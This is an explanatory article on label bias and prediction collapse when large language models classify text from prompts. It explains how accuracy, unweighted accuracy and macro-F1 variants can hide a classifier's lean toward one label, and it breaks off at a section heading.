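# Label bias and prediction collapse when large language models classify text from a prompt

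## What does it mean for a language model to be biased toward a label?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It can sort texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, without being trained for that task. The user writes a prompt that ends where the class name, or label, belongs, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. Label bias is the tendency of such a classifier to favour some labels regardless of the text. In the extreme case, called prediction collapse, the classifier gives nearly every text the same label.

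Researchers increasingly use these classifiers to annotate data (Cook and Song, 2026, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*), and language models now also screen content and grade other models' outputs (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026). A bias toward one label shifts all of these results toward that label. In an experiment in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), a model that graded answers with Yes or No accepted 86% of a sample, while human annotators accepted 56.5% of it.

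### From next-word prediction to classification

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a prompt for sentiment analysis that is about as short as such prompts get:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, which are texts with their labels. The last line contains the text to classify and ends after "Sentiment:". The model learned in training how documents tend to continue, and in a document with this pattern the next word is almost certainly "Negative" or "Positive". These are the label words, which stand for the classes in the prompt and in the answer. To classify another review, the user replaces "Amazing." with it and runs the prompt again, leaving the rest of the prompt and the model's weights unchanged.

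*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave these set-ups their usual names. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several, with room for roughly 10 to 100 in GPT-3. Unlike fine-tuning, which typically uses thousands of labelled examples or more, none of these set-ups changes the model's weights.

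K is the total number of demonstrations and k is the number per class, so a balanced prompt with C classes has K = k × C. The film prompt above has K = 2 and k = 1. Notation varies between papers. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) uses k = 8 to mean eight demonstrations in total, regardless of the number of classes.

### Two ways to read the answer

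One way is to score the labels. The user ignores the rest of the vocabulary and picks the label word with the highest probability. For an input x, a surrounding prompt P and a set of labels Y, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, P)$$

If a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.40 and "Negative" 0.10, with the remaining 0.50 spread over thousands of irrelevant words, the prediction is "Positive". Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to one gives 0.8 and 0.2.

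Comparing label probabilities is simple when each label is a single token, a word or part of a word that the model reads and writes as one unit. "Very positive" and "very negative" share their first token, so that token alone cannot distinguish them. Longer labels also tend to get lower total probabilities, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the likelihood per token for most of their tasks, but this does not always help. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran Llama 3.1 8B zero-shot on eight datasets. Its average macro-F1 (a mean over classes, out of 100) was 30.6 with raw label probabilities and 24.9 with length-normalised ones. Letting the model write freely and matching its text to the nearest label gave 40.4.

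The other way to read the answer is generation, in which the model writes text and a program searches it for a label. Often this is the only method available to the user. When *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, came out, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 offered no equivalent.

Parsing the model's answers can also introduce errors. Cook and Song searched for the longest label first, since a search for "positive" would also match "very positive". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a model answered "ancient" to all 200 inputs. Its tokenizer splits that word into "an" and "cient", so a parser that checked only the first token recorded no "ancient" answers, and the model's complete collapse appeared in the raw log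 as a formatting error.

Scoring and generation sometimes gave very different answers in early chat models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the most likely first token and the written answer of Llama-2-7B-chat differed on up to 66% of opinion-survey questions, partly because the model refused to answer or opened with a phrase such as "Sure". For Mixtral, a larger model of the same period, the two differed on only 9% of exam questions. In Cook and Song's tests of recent open models, plain written answers were 72.4% accurate and full-label scoring was 72.3% accurate, averaged over nine models and five datasets. Two methods can be equally accurate and still label individual texts differently. Guo and Yuan compared the share of inputs that received the first label of a pair under each method and found a gap of less than ten percentage points in 88% of 1,502 conditions,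 with one chat-tuned model accounting for many of the large gaps.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose a model labels 200 reviews, half of them truly positive. A confusion matrix counts the reviews by true class and by the label that the model gave:

| | Model's label: Positive | Model's label: Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 60 | 40 | 100 |
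| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Recall is calculated along a row, as the share of a class's true members that get its label. It is 90 of 100 for the positive class and 40 of 100 for the negative. Precision is calculated down a column, as the share of texts with a given label that truly belong to the class. Of the 150 reviews labeled "Positive", 90 are truly positive, so precision is 60%; for "Negative" it is 40 of 50, or 80%. The bottom row gives the predicted-label distribution, here 75% positive and 25% negative. The model gets 130 of 200 reviews right, an accuracy of 65%. Weighting the classes equally or by size gives the same accuracy here because they are the same size.

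The label this model overuses has high recall and low precision, and the label it underuses, "Negative", has the reverse. Someone who looked only at the precision of "Negative" would think the classifier works well.

### Label bias and prediction collapse

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe label bias as a tendency to assign higher probability to certain answers regardless of the input. A small formula makes "regardless of the input" more exact. Write the model's score for a review x as log-odds, and split it in two:

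$$\log \frac{p(\text{Positive} \mid x, P)}{p(\text{Negative} \mid x, P)} = e(x) + b$$

Here e(x) is the evidence the model draws from the review, and b is a constant that comes from the model and the prompt. If b is zero, the label depends only on the evidence. If b is above zero, the model also labels mildly negative reviews "Positive". Adding b shifts every review's score by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

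Real models fit this picture only roughly, but sometimes the fit is close. With one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave high probabilities to "Positive" so often that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. The probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones, so moving the cut-off to 0.68, which is equivalent to subtracting a b of about 0.75, made the same outputs 94% accurate.

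Psychologists describe this bias with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the theory to diagnose a drop in performance from a confusion matrix. A hit is a positive review labeled "Positive", and a false alarm is a negative review given that label. A shift of criterion tends to raise both rates, while lost sensitivity tends to raise false alarms and lower hits. The model in the table has 90% hits and 60% false alarms, compared with 65% and 35% for an even-handed model. Both rates are 25 points higher but accuracy is the same, which indicates a criterion shifted toward "Positive".

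The distinction can matter in practice. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. With each of five prompts, none of them labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages "AI", even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages. He also collected confidence ratings. Given a random pair of one AI and one human message, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI message as more AI-like 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. This suggests that the model had usable evidence but set its criterion far toward "human". For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20% to 34%, which is worse than guessing. A constant b cannot explain that result, because it cannot reverse the order of the ratings.

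A model that clearly favors one answer may be favoring the verdict, the answer word or that word's position in the list of options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* points out that in a yes/no question all three coincide in one token. One remedy is to reverse the coding, so that "No" means what "Yes" meant before. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this and gets one criterion from each coding. It writes the first as a threshold on the evidence plus the pull of the word itself, and the second as the same threshold minus that pull, so half the difference between them is the pull of the word. In the paper's main wording, 18 of 21 models answered "Yes" less often than the stated rule called for. "Label bias" commonly covers both the threshold on the evidence and the pull of the word.

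Prediction collapse happens when b far outweighs e(x), or when e(x) hardly varies from text to text. The model would then label every review in the table "Positive". Recall would be 100% for the positive class and 0% for the negative, precision for "Negative" would be undefined (zero divided by zero), and accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. Guo and Yuan call this label collapse and define it as output that does not depend on the query. When they used "circle" and "square" as label words with eight balanced demonstrations, all five of their models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, answered "circle" for practically every input. With "positive" and "negative", four of the five answered "positive" for about 90% of a balanced set, and the fifth split its answers evenly.

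### What label bias is not

A classifier can make many mistakes without being biased toward one label. Ahmad and colleagues tested a grader on the same 200 answers with two different prompts. With two Yes and two No demonstrations in the prompt, the grader wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42. With three Yes and one No, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. The second prompt led to fewer errors in total (73 against 82) but made the grader far more biased toward accepting answers.

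A very low score on one class doesn't prove bias either. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports zero-shot results on classifying types of armed attack. On a residual class called "Unknown", Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek V3 had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.65 for a fine-tuned model, probably because they weren't given the human coders' definition of "Unknown". *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) sorts the shortfalls of a commercial zero-shot classifier by cause, including annotation rules that the prompt never stated and label sets of a hundred or more options. Better instructions may fix the first of these, but subtracting a constant from a label's score will not, because the definition would still be missing.

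A model's predicted labels should be compared with the true distribution, not with an even split, so giving one label most of the time isn't bias if most of the texts belong to that class. If 180 of 200 reviews are positive, a good classifier should label about 180 of them "Positive". *RBCorr* (2026) plots predicted shares for several models and finds a moderate lean to "No" on yes/no questions. On datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, it finds that Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Never using a label is suspicious if any of the texts belong to that class, but a 60% share of "No" is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should have been "No". Fei and colleagues' example is stronger because the true distribution is known. They ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on a set of tweets with nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral ones, and it labelled most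 of them hateful.

Label bias is different from social bias, which is unequal treatment of groups of people. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), for instance, compares a model's accuracy across personas. Label bias concerns classes, and a model that favors "circle" over "square" harms no group. The two can overlap, since a moderation system that overuses "hateful" may silence some communities more than others. Detecting this would take a separate confusion matrix for each group, because a matrix for the whole dataset combines them.

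"Model collapse" usually means that models degrade when they are trained on text that other models generated. Prediction collapse does not require such training, and changing the label words in the prompt can be enough to cause it. However, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also uses "model collapse" for a classifier that predicts almost none of one class after training on numerical representations of text. In one of its tests, the classifier gave only one record from Arkansas the negative label. The symptom is the same as in prediction collapse, but it arose in training, without a prompt.

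## How can accuracy, precision and recall hide the bias?

The film-review classifier in the confusion matrix above labelled three quarters of a balanced test set "Positive" and was still 65% accurate. On an unbalanced test set, accuracy can hide a complete collapse. If 900 of 1,000 texts belong to class A and 100 to class B, a model that always answers A is 90% accurate. Whether a published score reveals the collapse depends on how it combines the results for the two classes.

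### Four summary scores

For each class i, let n_i be the number of texts that truly belong to it, m_i the number of texts that get its label, and c_i the number that are in both groups. Recall, precision and F1 for the class are then

$$R_i = \frac{c_i}{n_i}, \qquad P_i = \frac{c_i}{m_i}, \qquad F1_i = \frac{2 P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i} = \frac{2c_i}{m_i + n_i}$$

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low if either precision or recall is low. With N texts in total and C classes, the four usual summary scores are

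$$\text{WA} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} R_i \qquad \text{UA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i$$

$$\text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i F1_i \qquad \text{Weighted F1} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} F1_i$$

Weighted accuracy (WA) is the same as ordinary accuracy. It averages the accuracy of each class, c_i/n_i, weighted by the class's share of the texts, n_i/N. The n_i cancels, leaving the number of correct answers divided by the total number of texts, N. A class with nine times as many texts as another therefore has nine times the influence on WA. Unweighted accuracy (UA) gives every class the same influence, whatever its size.

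Here are the four scores for five models on the 900/100 test set:

| Model's behaviour | Recall of A | Recall of B | WA | UA | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.853 |
| Always answers B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| Guesses at random (typical result) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
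| Answers B five times, always correctly | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.864 |
| Finds 20 B texts, mislabels 45 A texts | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.863 |

Always answering A and always answering B are equally useless for telling the classes apart, and both have a UA of 0.50. Their WAs are 0.90 and 0.10 only because 90% of the test set is A and 10% is B.

WA can also fall while UA rises. Compared with always answering A, the model in the last row gets 20 more B texts right and 45 more A texts wrong. That is a net loss of 25 correct answers in 1,000 texts, so WA drops from 0.900 to 0.875. But recall rises by 0.20 for B and falls by only 0.05 for A, so UA rises from 0.500 to 0.575. A researcher who picks prompts by WA would therefore keep the prompt that makes the model always answer A.

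When a paper reports both scores, the difference between them is informative. With two classes and a share w of the texts in class A,

$$\text{WA} - \text{UA} = \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(R_A - R_B)$$

For the last model, the gap is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A WA well above the UA means that the model has higher recall on the larger class than on the smaller one. With the same recalls, the gap would be only 0.075 on a 60/40 test set and zero on a 50/50 set, so a small gap doesn't show that a model has similar recall on both classes.

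Published results show the same dependence on class balance. To recognise emotions, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *From Generative to Discriminative*, trained a language model that also takes speech as input. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues in four classes of broadly similar size, their best system had a weighted accuracy (WA) of 76.8, an unweighted accuracy (UA) of 77.5 and a macro-F1 of 77.0 (out of 100). On MELD, which has seven emotions from the television series *Friends*, some of them rare, a comparable system had a WA of 54.5, a weighted F1 of 53.1 and a macro-F1 of 36.5. Macro-F1 can also fall well below accuracy in zero-shot text classification. In *RTI-Bench* (2026), Mistral 7B classified Indian right-to-information rulings by outcome with 57.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 37.0%.

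Researchers disagree about weighted F1. *Relational graph-driven differential denoising and diffusion attention fusion* (2026) recommends it for unbalanced data because it is especially sensitive to rare emotions. *Weakly-supervised Multi-task Learning for Multimodal Affect Recognition* (2021) rejects it because the rare class supplies only a small part of the total, and reports that weighted F1 on IEMOCAP rose a lot just by raising the cut-off for detecting an emotion. The 900/100 set mostly supports the objection, since class B can contribute at most 0.10 to the score and a model that never answers B still gets 0.853. Weighted F1 is slightly more sensitive to B than WA is, rising to 0.863 for the last model in the table while WA falls, but a difference of 0.01 is easy to miss.

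Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy and proved that an additional error can raise weighted F1. The model that always answers B is an example. If the test set gains one more B text and the model wrongly labels it A, weighted F1 rises from 0.01818 to 0.01833, because the extra text gives more weight to B, the only class with an F1 above zero.

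### Other meanings of "weighted accuracy"

Speech-emotion research commonly, but not always, uses WA and UA in the senses given above, as Watawana and colleagues do. *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (2022) swaps the names, using UA for the share of all answers that are correct and WA for the mean of the two recalls. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) also calls overall accuracy "unweighted", but defines weighted accuracy as per-class accuracy weighted by class size. If per-class accuracy means recall, its two measures are always equal.

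Work on recognising emotions from video, sound and text together often uses a different formula. Dai, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal End-to-End Sparse Model for Emotion Recognition*, treat each emotion in a dataset called CMU-MOSEI as a yes/no question and define weighted accuracy as

$$\text{WAcc} = \frac{TP \times N/P + TN}{2N} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

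Here P and N are the numbers of truly positive and negative clips, and TP and TN are the numbers of each that the model classifies correctly. The right-hand side is UA, the mean of the two recalls. The paper uses UA because most clips are negative for any given emotion, so a model that always answers "no" would have high plain accuracy.

Both names make sense because they refer to different weights. WA, as defined above, weights each class by its size. Getting UA from plain accuracy requires weighting each text instead, with more weight for texts of rare classes. *mlr_measures_classif.bacc*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library in R, describes balanced accuracy (another name for UA) as accuracy with class-balanced sample weights.

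Spam filtering has a third meaning, in which the weights stand for costs. Losing a legitimate message is worse than letting spam through, so *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a paper from 2000, counts each legitimate message as if it were λ messages:

$$\text{WAcc} = \frac{\lambda\, l + s}{\lambda L + S}$$

L and S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages, and l and s are the numbers of each that the filter classifies correctly. With L = 900, S = 100 and λ = 9, using no filter scores 8,100/8,200, or 0.988. The paper warns that such values are often misleadingly high and uses the no-filter score as its baseline.

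The same predictions can get very different scores depending on the formula. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three speech-emotion systems on 65 clips, 38 of them "Neutral". Two systems made identical predictions and got 40 clips right, two more than a system that always answered "Neutral" would have. For these predictions, the paper reports 61.5% "unweighted accuracy", 87.2% "macro-averaged per-class accuracy", and two versions of "weighted accuracy", 92.5% and 24.6%.

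The 61.5% is WA, or 40 correct out of 65. The 24.6% matches UA, the mean of the six recalls, which were 97.4% for "Neutral", 50% for "Happy" and zero for the other four emotions. The two high figures come from treating each emotion as its own yes/no question. A system that never answers "Anger" is right about the 62 clips that are not angry, so it gets 95% on "Anger" without detecting any. The 87.2% is plain accuracy on another scale. Every wrong answer causes two yes/no errors, one for the true emotion and one for the emotion given, so the average over C classes is 1 − 2(1 − WA)/C.

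The names weighted average recall (WAR) and unweighted average recall (UAR) avoid most of this confusion because they include the quantity being averaged. *Emotion-LLaMA* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a WAR of 59.37 and a UAR of 45.59 for its model on film clips from the DFEW dataset. The gap of almost 14 points indicates that recall was generally higher for the more common emotions.

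### Precision and recall of a single label

Per-class figures avoid the problem of averaging, but the figures for a single class can mislead just as badly. As with the film reviews, the favoured label has high recall, and if its class is large enough, it has high precision too. On the 900/100 set, always answering A produces a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95 for class A. A reader who saw only those three numbers would think the model detects A very well.

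A label that the model rarely predicts can still have perfect precision. The model that answers B five times, each time correctly, has a precision of 1.00 for B but a recall of 0.05, because it misses 95 of the 100 B texts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case in a judge, a classifier that checks other models' outputs. The judge had perfect precision for the behaviour it was meant to detect but found only 20% of the instances. It was still 84% accurate because the behaviour occurred in only a fifth of the outputs.

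Precision also depends on the class mix, while recall does not, as long as the texts within each class stay similar. Opitz gives a formula for estimating precision on a new set of texts from recall:

$$P_i \approx \frac{R_i \times \text{share of texts in class } i}{\text{share of texts given label } i}$$

Precision for B can change with the share of B texts even when the model's bias against B stays the same. The model with recalls of 0.95 for A and 0.20 for B answers B 65 times on the 900/100 set and is right 20 times, a precision of 0.31. On an evenly split set, it would answer B for 20% of the B texts and 5% of the A texts, or 12.5% of all texts, and its precision for B would be 0.10/0.125 = 0.80.

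Software packages differ in how they treat the undefined precision of a label that the model never gives. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the function *precision_score* records it as 0 by default and issues a warning, but users can have it recorded as 1 or left out of the average. The documentation includes an example with six texts, two from each of three classes, and a model that gives them all the first label. That label's precision is 0.33. Mean precision over the three classes is 0.11 if the two undefined values count as 0, 0.78 if they count as 1, and 0.33 if they are left out.

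The R packages of tidymodels (2025) also issue a warning, but when there are more than two classes they drop labels with undefined precision from both the average precision and the average F1. This can make a collapsed model look good. With four classes of equal size, a model that always gives the same label has an F1 of 0.40 for that label. Counting the other three labels as zero gives a macro-F1 of 0.10, while dropping them gives 0.40, which is higher than the 0.25 that random guessing would get. Zero is the better value because the count form of F1 above, 2c/(m + n), is defined for a label that the model never gives and equals zero.

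Language models can also distort the scores by answering with something that isn't a label. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the true answers or the predictions. If the model that always answers A writes "neutral" once, and the parser keeps that word as a prediction, the average covers three classes instead of two and mean precision falls from 0.45 to 0.30. Leaving out unusable answers raises the scores instead. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) reports scores that exclude about 31.6% of the zero-shot answers from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, because they matched no valid label. An accuracy of 80% on the remaining answers would be about 55% if the unusable ones counted as errors.

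### What unweighted accuracy leaves out

UA is much lower than WA for a model that always answers A on the 900/100 set, but it does not measure label bias. On a balanced test set, n_i/N equals 1/C for every class, so WA and UA are equal. A model that gives every text the same label has a recall of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so its UA is 1/C. Random guessing also scores 1/C on average. A UA of 0.25 on four classes could therefore come from a model that always gives the same label or from one that guesses at random and spreads its answers evenly.

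Macro-F1 does separate these two cases on balanced data. The label that a collapsed model always gives has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/C, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{C} \times 1}{\frac{1}{C} + 1} = \frac{2}{C+1}$$

All other classes have an F1 of zero. Dividing by C gives

$$\text{Macro-F1}_{\text{constant}} = \frac{2}{C(C+1)}$$

On a balanced set, a model that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 0.33 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.10 for four. Random guessing scores about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. A macro-F1 near the constant-answer value, together with a UA near 1/C, is therefore strong evidence of collapse on a balanced set. On unbalanced data, a collapsed model can score higher than random guessing. On the 900/100 set, always answering A has a macro-F1 of 0.47, compared with about 0.40 for random guessing.

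UA also stays the same when a gain in one class's recall offsets an equal loss in another's. A model with recalls of 0.95 for class A and 0.20 for class B has the same UA as a model with a recall of 0.575 for both, although the first model misses 80% of B texts. Opitz discusses the geometric mean of the recalls as an alternative that distinguishes the two models. It is √(0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.44 for the first and 0.575 for the second, and it is zero for any model that misses every text in a class.

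The choice of metric can change a competition's ranking. Opitz recalculated the results of a 2017 contest in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, part of the annual SemEval series of language-processing competitions. The organisers ranked 37 systems by UA, and two tied for first with 68.1. One of these winners had recalls of 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2 for the three classes. The fifth-placed system had a UA of 66.9, but its recalls were more even, at 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8, and it had the highest accuracy among the top eight. The geometric mean of its recalls was slightly higher than that winner's, 66.8 to 66.5.

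Small classes make UA unstable. In Yeung and colleagues' clinic recordings, only three of the 65 clips were labelled "Anger", and no system recognised any of them. One correct answer would have raised recall for "Anger" from zero to a third and UA by 5.6 percentage points, but WA by only 1.5. The reference labels were also doubtful. Agreement between the human annotators on "Surprised", which had four clips, was barely above chance, yet that class made up a sixth of UA. Collot and colleagues, who argue in favour of UA, list this sensitivity to rare and noisily labelled classes among its limitations.

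A model can have a higher UA than another and still predict a less accurate distribution of labels. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% truly violated a safety policy. Judge A found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless outputs, while judge B found 57% and cleared 92%. Judge A had the higher UA (0.81 to 0.75), and judge B had the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85). But judge A flagged 196 outputs and judge B flagged 116, so judge A overstated the true number of violations, 83, by more. Metrics designed for label bias, such as RSD and BiasScore, therefore measure the differences between labels instead of averaging across them.

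### Two formulas for macro-F1

Two different calculations go by the name macro-F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the one used so far "averaged F1", because it computes F1 for each class and then takes the mean. "F1 of averages" starts with the mean precision and mean recall over all classes, and takes the harmonic mean of those two numbers:

$$\text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

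For the model that answers B five times, always correctly, precision is 0.905 for A and 1.00 for B, with a mean of 0.952. Mean recall is 0.525. F1 of averages, computed from these two means, is 0.68, while averaged F1 is 0.52. Averaged F1 is lower because it combines B's perfect precision only with B's own recall of 0.05, which gives B an F1 of 0.095. In F1 of averages, A's high recall offsets B's low recall.

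Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1 and that the gap can approach 0.5. They illustrate this with a test set of 100 texts from one class and 10,100 from the other. The model gives the rare label to every text except 100 members of the common class. F1 of averages is 0.505, while averaged F1 is 0.020. With 5,000 errors in each direction, both formulas give 0.020. The gap in the first case is large because all the errors run in one direction, as a strong label bias makes them do.

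The choice of formula can even change which of two classifiers ranks higher. In another of their examples, adding a bias toward one class raised F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they use.

If undefined precision counts as zero, both macro-F1 formulas give a fully collapsed model the same score, which is 0.474 for always answering A on the 900/100 set. The scores differ as soon as the model uses the neglected label. One correct B answer among the 1,000 raises F1 of averages to 0.66, because the precision of B jumps from 0 to 1, but it raises averaged F1 only to 0.48. A prompt change that appears to raise macro-F1 by almost 0.2 may therefore have corrected only one text.

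### Which score suits which purpose

Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent SemEval classification contests. Only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric, and only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for choosing it. Many papers in the field pick a "macro" score because their data are unbalanced, without stating what the score is meant to correct.

His own analysis compares metrics on five properties. One is prevalence invariance, meaning the score stays the same when a class becomes more or less common, as long as the model's error rates within each class don't change. Another is chance correction, meaning no classifier that ignores its input can score above a known limit. Of the standard metrics he examines, only UA has all five properties. Accuracy has only one, which is that a correct answer never lowers the score and a wrong answer never raises it. Macro-F1 lacks prevalence invariance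 but partly reflects how well the predicted-label distribution matches the true one, which can be useful when the test set resembles the data of interest.

Opitz doesn't conclude that UA is always best. Accuracy estimates the probability that the model will classify the next text correctly, provided that text comes from the same mix of classes as the test set. If 90% of a company's messages are class A and all mistakes are equally bad, always answering A causes 100 errors per 1,000 messages, while the model with recalls of 0.95 and 0.20 causes 125. Always answering A is therefore better in this case, and WA ranks the two correctly.

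Which model ranks higher depends on the class distribution. If w is the share of class A, the model that always answers A has an accuracy of w, and the model that sometimes answers B has an accuracy of 0.20 + 0.75w. The two are equal at w = 0.8. Below that share, the second model is more accurate, and at an even split it scores 0.575 against 0.500. Opitz therefore advises researchers to start from the class distribution they expect in use, to lean toward macro scores when that distribution is uncertain, and to consider reporting accuracy and UA together, along with the recall of every class if there are only a few.

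The assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally serious matters as much as the assumption about the mix. On the 900/100 set, UA equals accuracy with each B text counted nine times, so choosing UA means treating a missed B text as nine times as bad as a missed A text. That may be roughly right for threats of violence among ordinary messages and quite wrong for spam, where mistakes on the common class are the more serious ones. When the seriousness of each mistake is known, it is better to put it into the score directly, as the spam researchers did.

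UA has a stronger claim when the purpose is to compare how often different models do something. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the violations and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless outputs. If x is the true rate of violations, the measured rate is

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

A true difference of Δx between two models then produces a measured difference of (TPR − FPR) × Δx. The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, which equals 2 × UA − 1. If a judge gives every output the same label, J is zero, and so is the measured difference between any two models. With the two judges above, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 6 points with judge A and 5 with judge B, even though judge A overstates the rate itself by more.

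Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated choices among three judges. The judge with the highest UA was the one that best ranked five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for the F1 of the violation class. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so about half were worse than guessing. UA's advantage may differ among judges that are all reasonably good. The argument also depends on a judge having the same error rates for every model it evaluates, which is not the case if the judge favours outputs from models related to it.

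For any score, a useful baseline is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. *Op-Fed* (2025), a dataset of sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, reports this baseline beside the accuracy of zero-shot language models. One yes/no task is to decide whether a sentence needs more context. Always giving the more common answer would be 85% accurate, but GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, was only 28% accurate. Even if all its correct answers were in the larger class, it must have misclassified at least two thirds of that class.

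## How can the bias be measured directly?

The simplest check is to compare the distribution of predicted labels with the true one. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MultiSoc-4D* with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 500 Bengali social-media comments that people had also labelled. They divided the number of times the models gave a label by the number of times people gave it. People marked 46 comments as hateful and the models marked 14 on average, a ratio of 0.30. For "Neutral" sentiment the ratio was 1.23. The ratio measures the size of a bias but doesn't identify its cause. Part of the bias here probably came from the prompt, which told the models to answer "No" or "Neutral" when they were unsure.

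Averaging over models can hide a bias. People gave the label "Negative" 90 times. Claude gave it 231 times, and the other three models gave it 19 to 29 times each. The average for the four models was 75.5, only a little below the human count.

Errors can also cancel within one model. On average, the models found about 9 of the 46 hateful comments and missed about 37. The other 5 of their 14 "hateful" labels went to comments that people considered harmless. Recall was therefore 0.20, lower than the 0.30 ratio of "hateful" labels to hateful comments. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains that accurate classification requires a small sum of false positives and false negatives, FP + FN, while an accurate count only requires a small difference, |FP − FN|. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect classifier that predicts exactly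 the right number of positives, 1,000, because its two kinds of error cancel. Labeling a balanced test set by coin toss would also give about the right number of positives.

With two classes, the counts match when

$$n_A(1 - R_A) = n_B(1 - R_B)$$

If a model's label counts are correct on a test set with 900 A texts and 100 B texts, its miss rate for B is nine times its miss rate for A. For example, a model with recalls of 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B has correct counts. A model with a recall of 0.90 for both classes gives label B to 180 texts instead of 100. So on unbalanced two-class data, an imperfect model cannot have both equal recalls and correct counts. With three or more classes, errors can cancel out in the counts even when the test set is balanced. A model that labels every A text correctly but always swaps B and C has correct counts and gets two thirds of the texts wrong.

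Counting how often a model uses each tag can reveal a bias that its F1 score doesn't show. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) tested six language models that tagged texts about homelessness. The best had a macro-F1 of 44.5 out of 100, which the paper calls viable at face value. But the models' tag shares were off by 10 to 60 percentage points, enough to change which views seemed common. Every model overused the tag for "not in my backyard" attitudes and underused the tag for factual claims.

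*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses a single measure, CKLD, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true label distributions and is zero when they match. The paper also reports the standard deviation of the recalls, which detects the model that swaps B and C. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes both measures because they require true labels and don't show whether a model would change its answer if the options were reordered.

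### RSD and BiasScore

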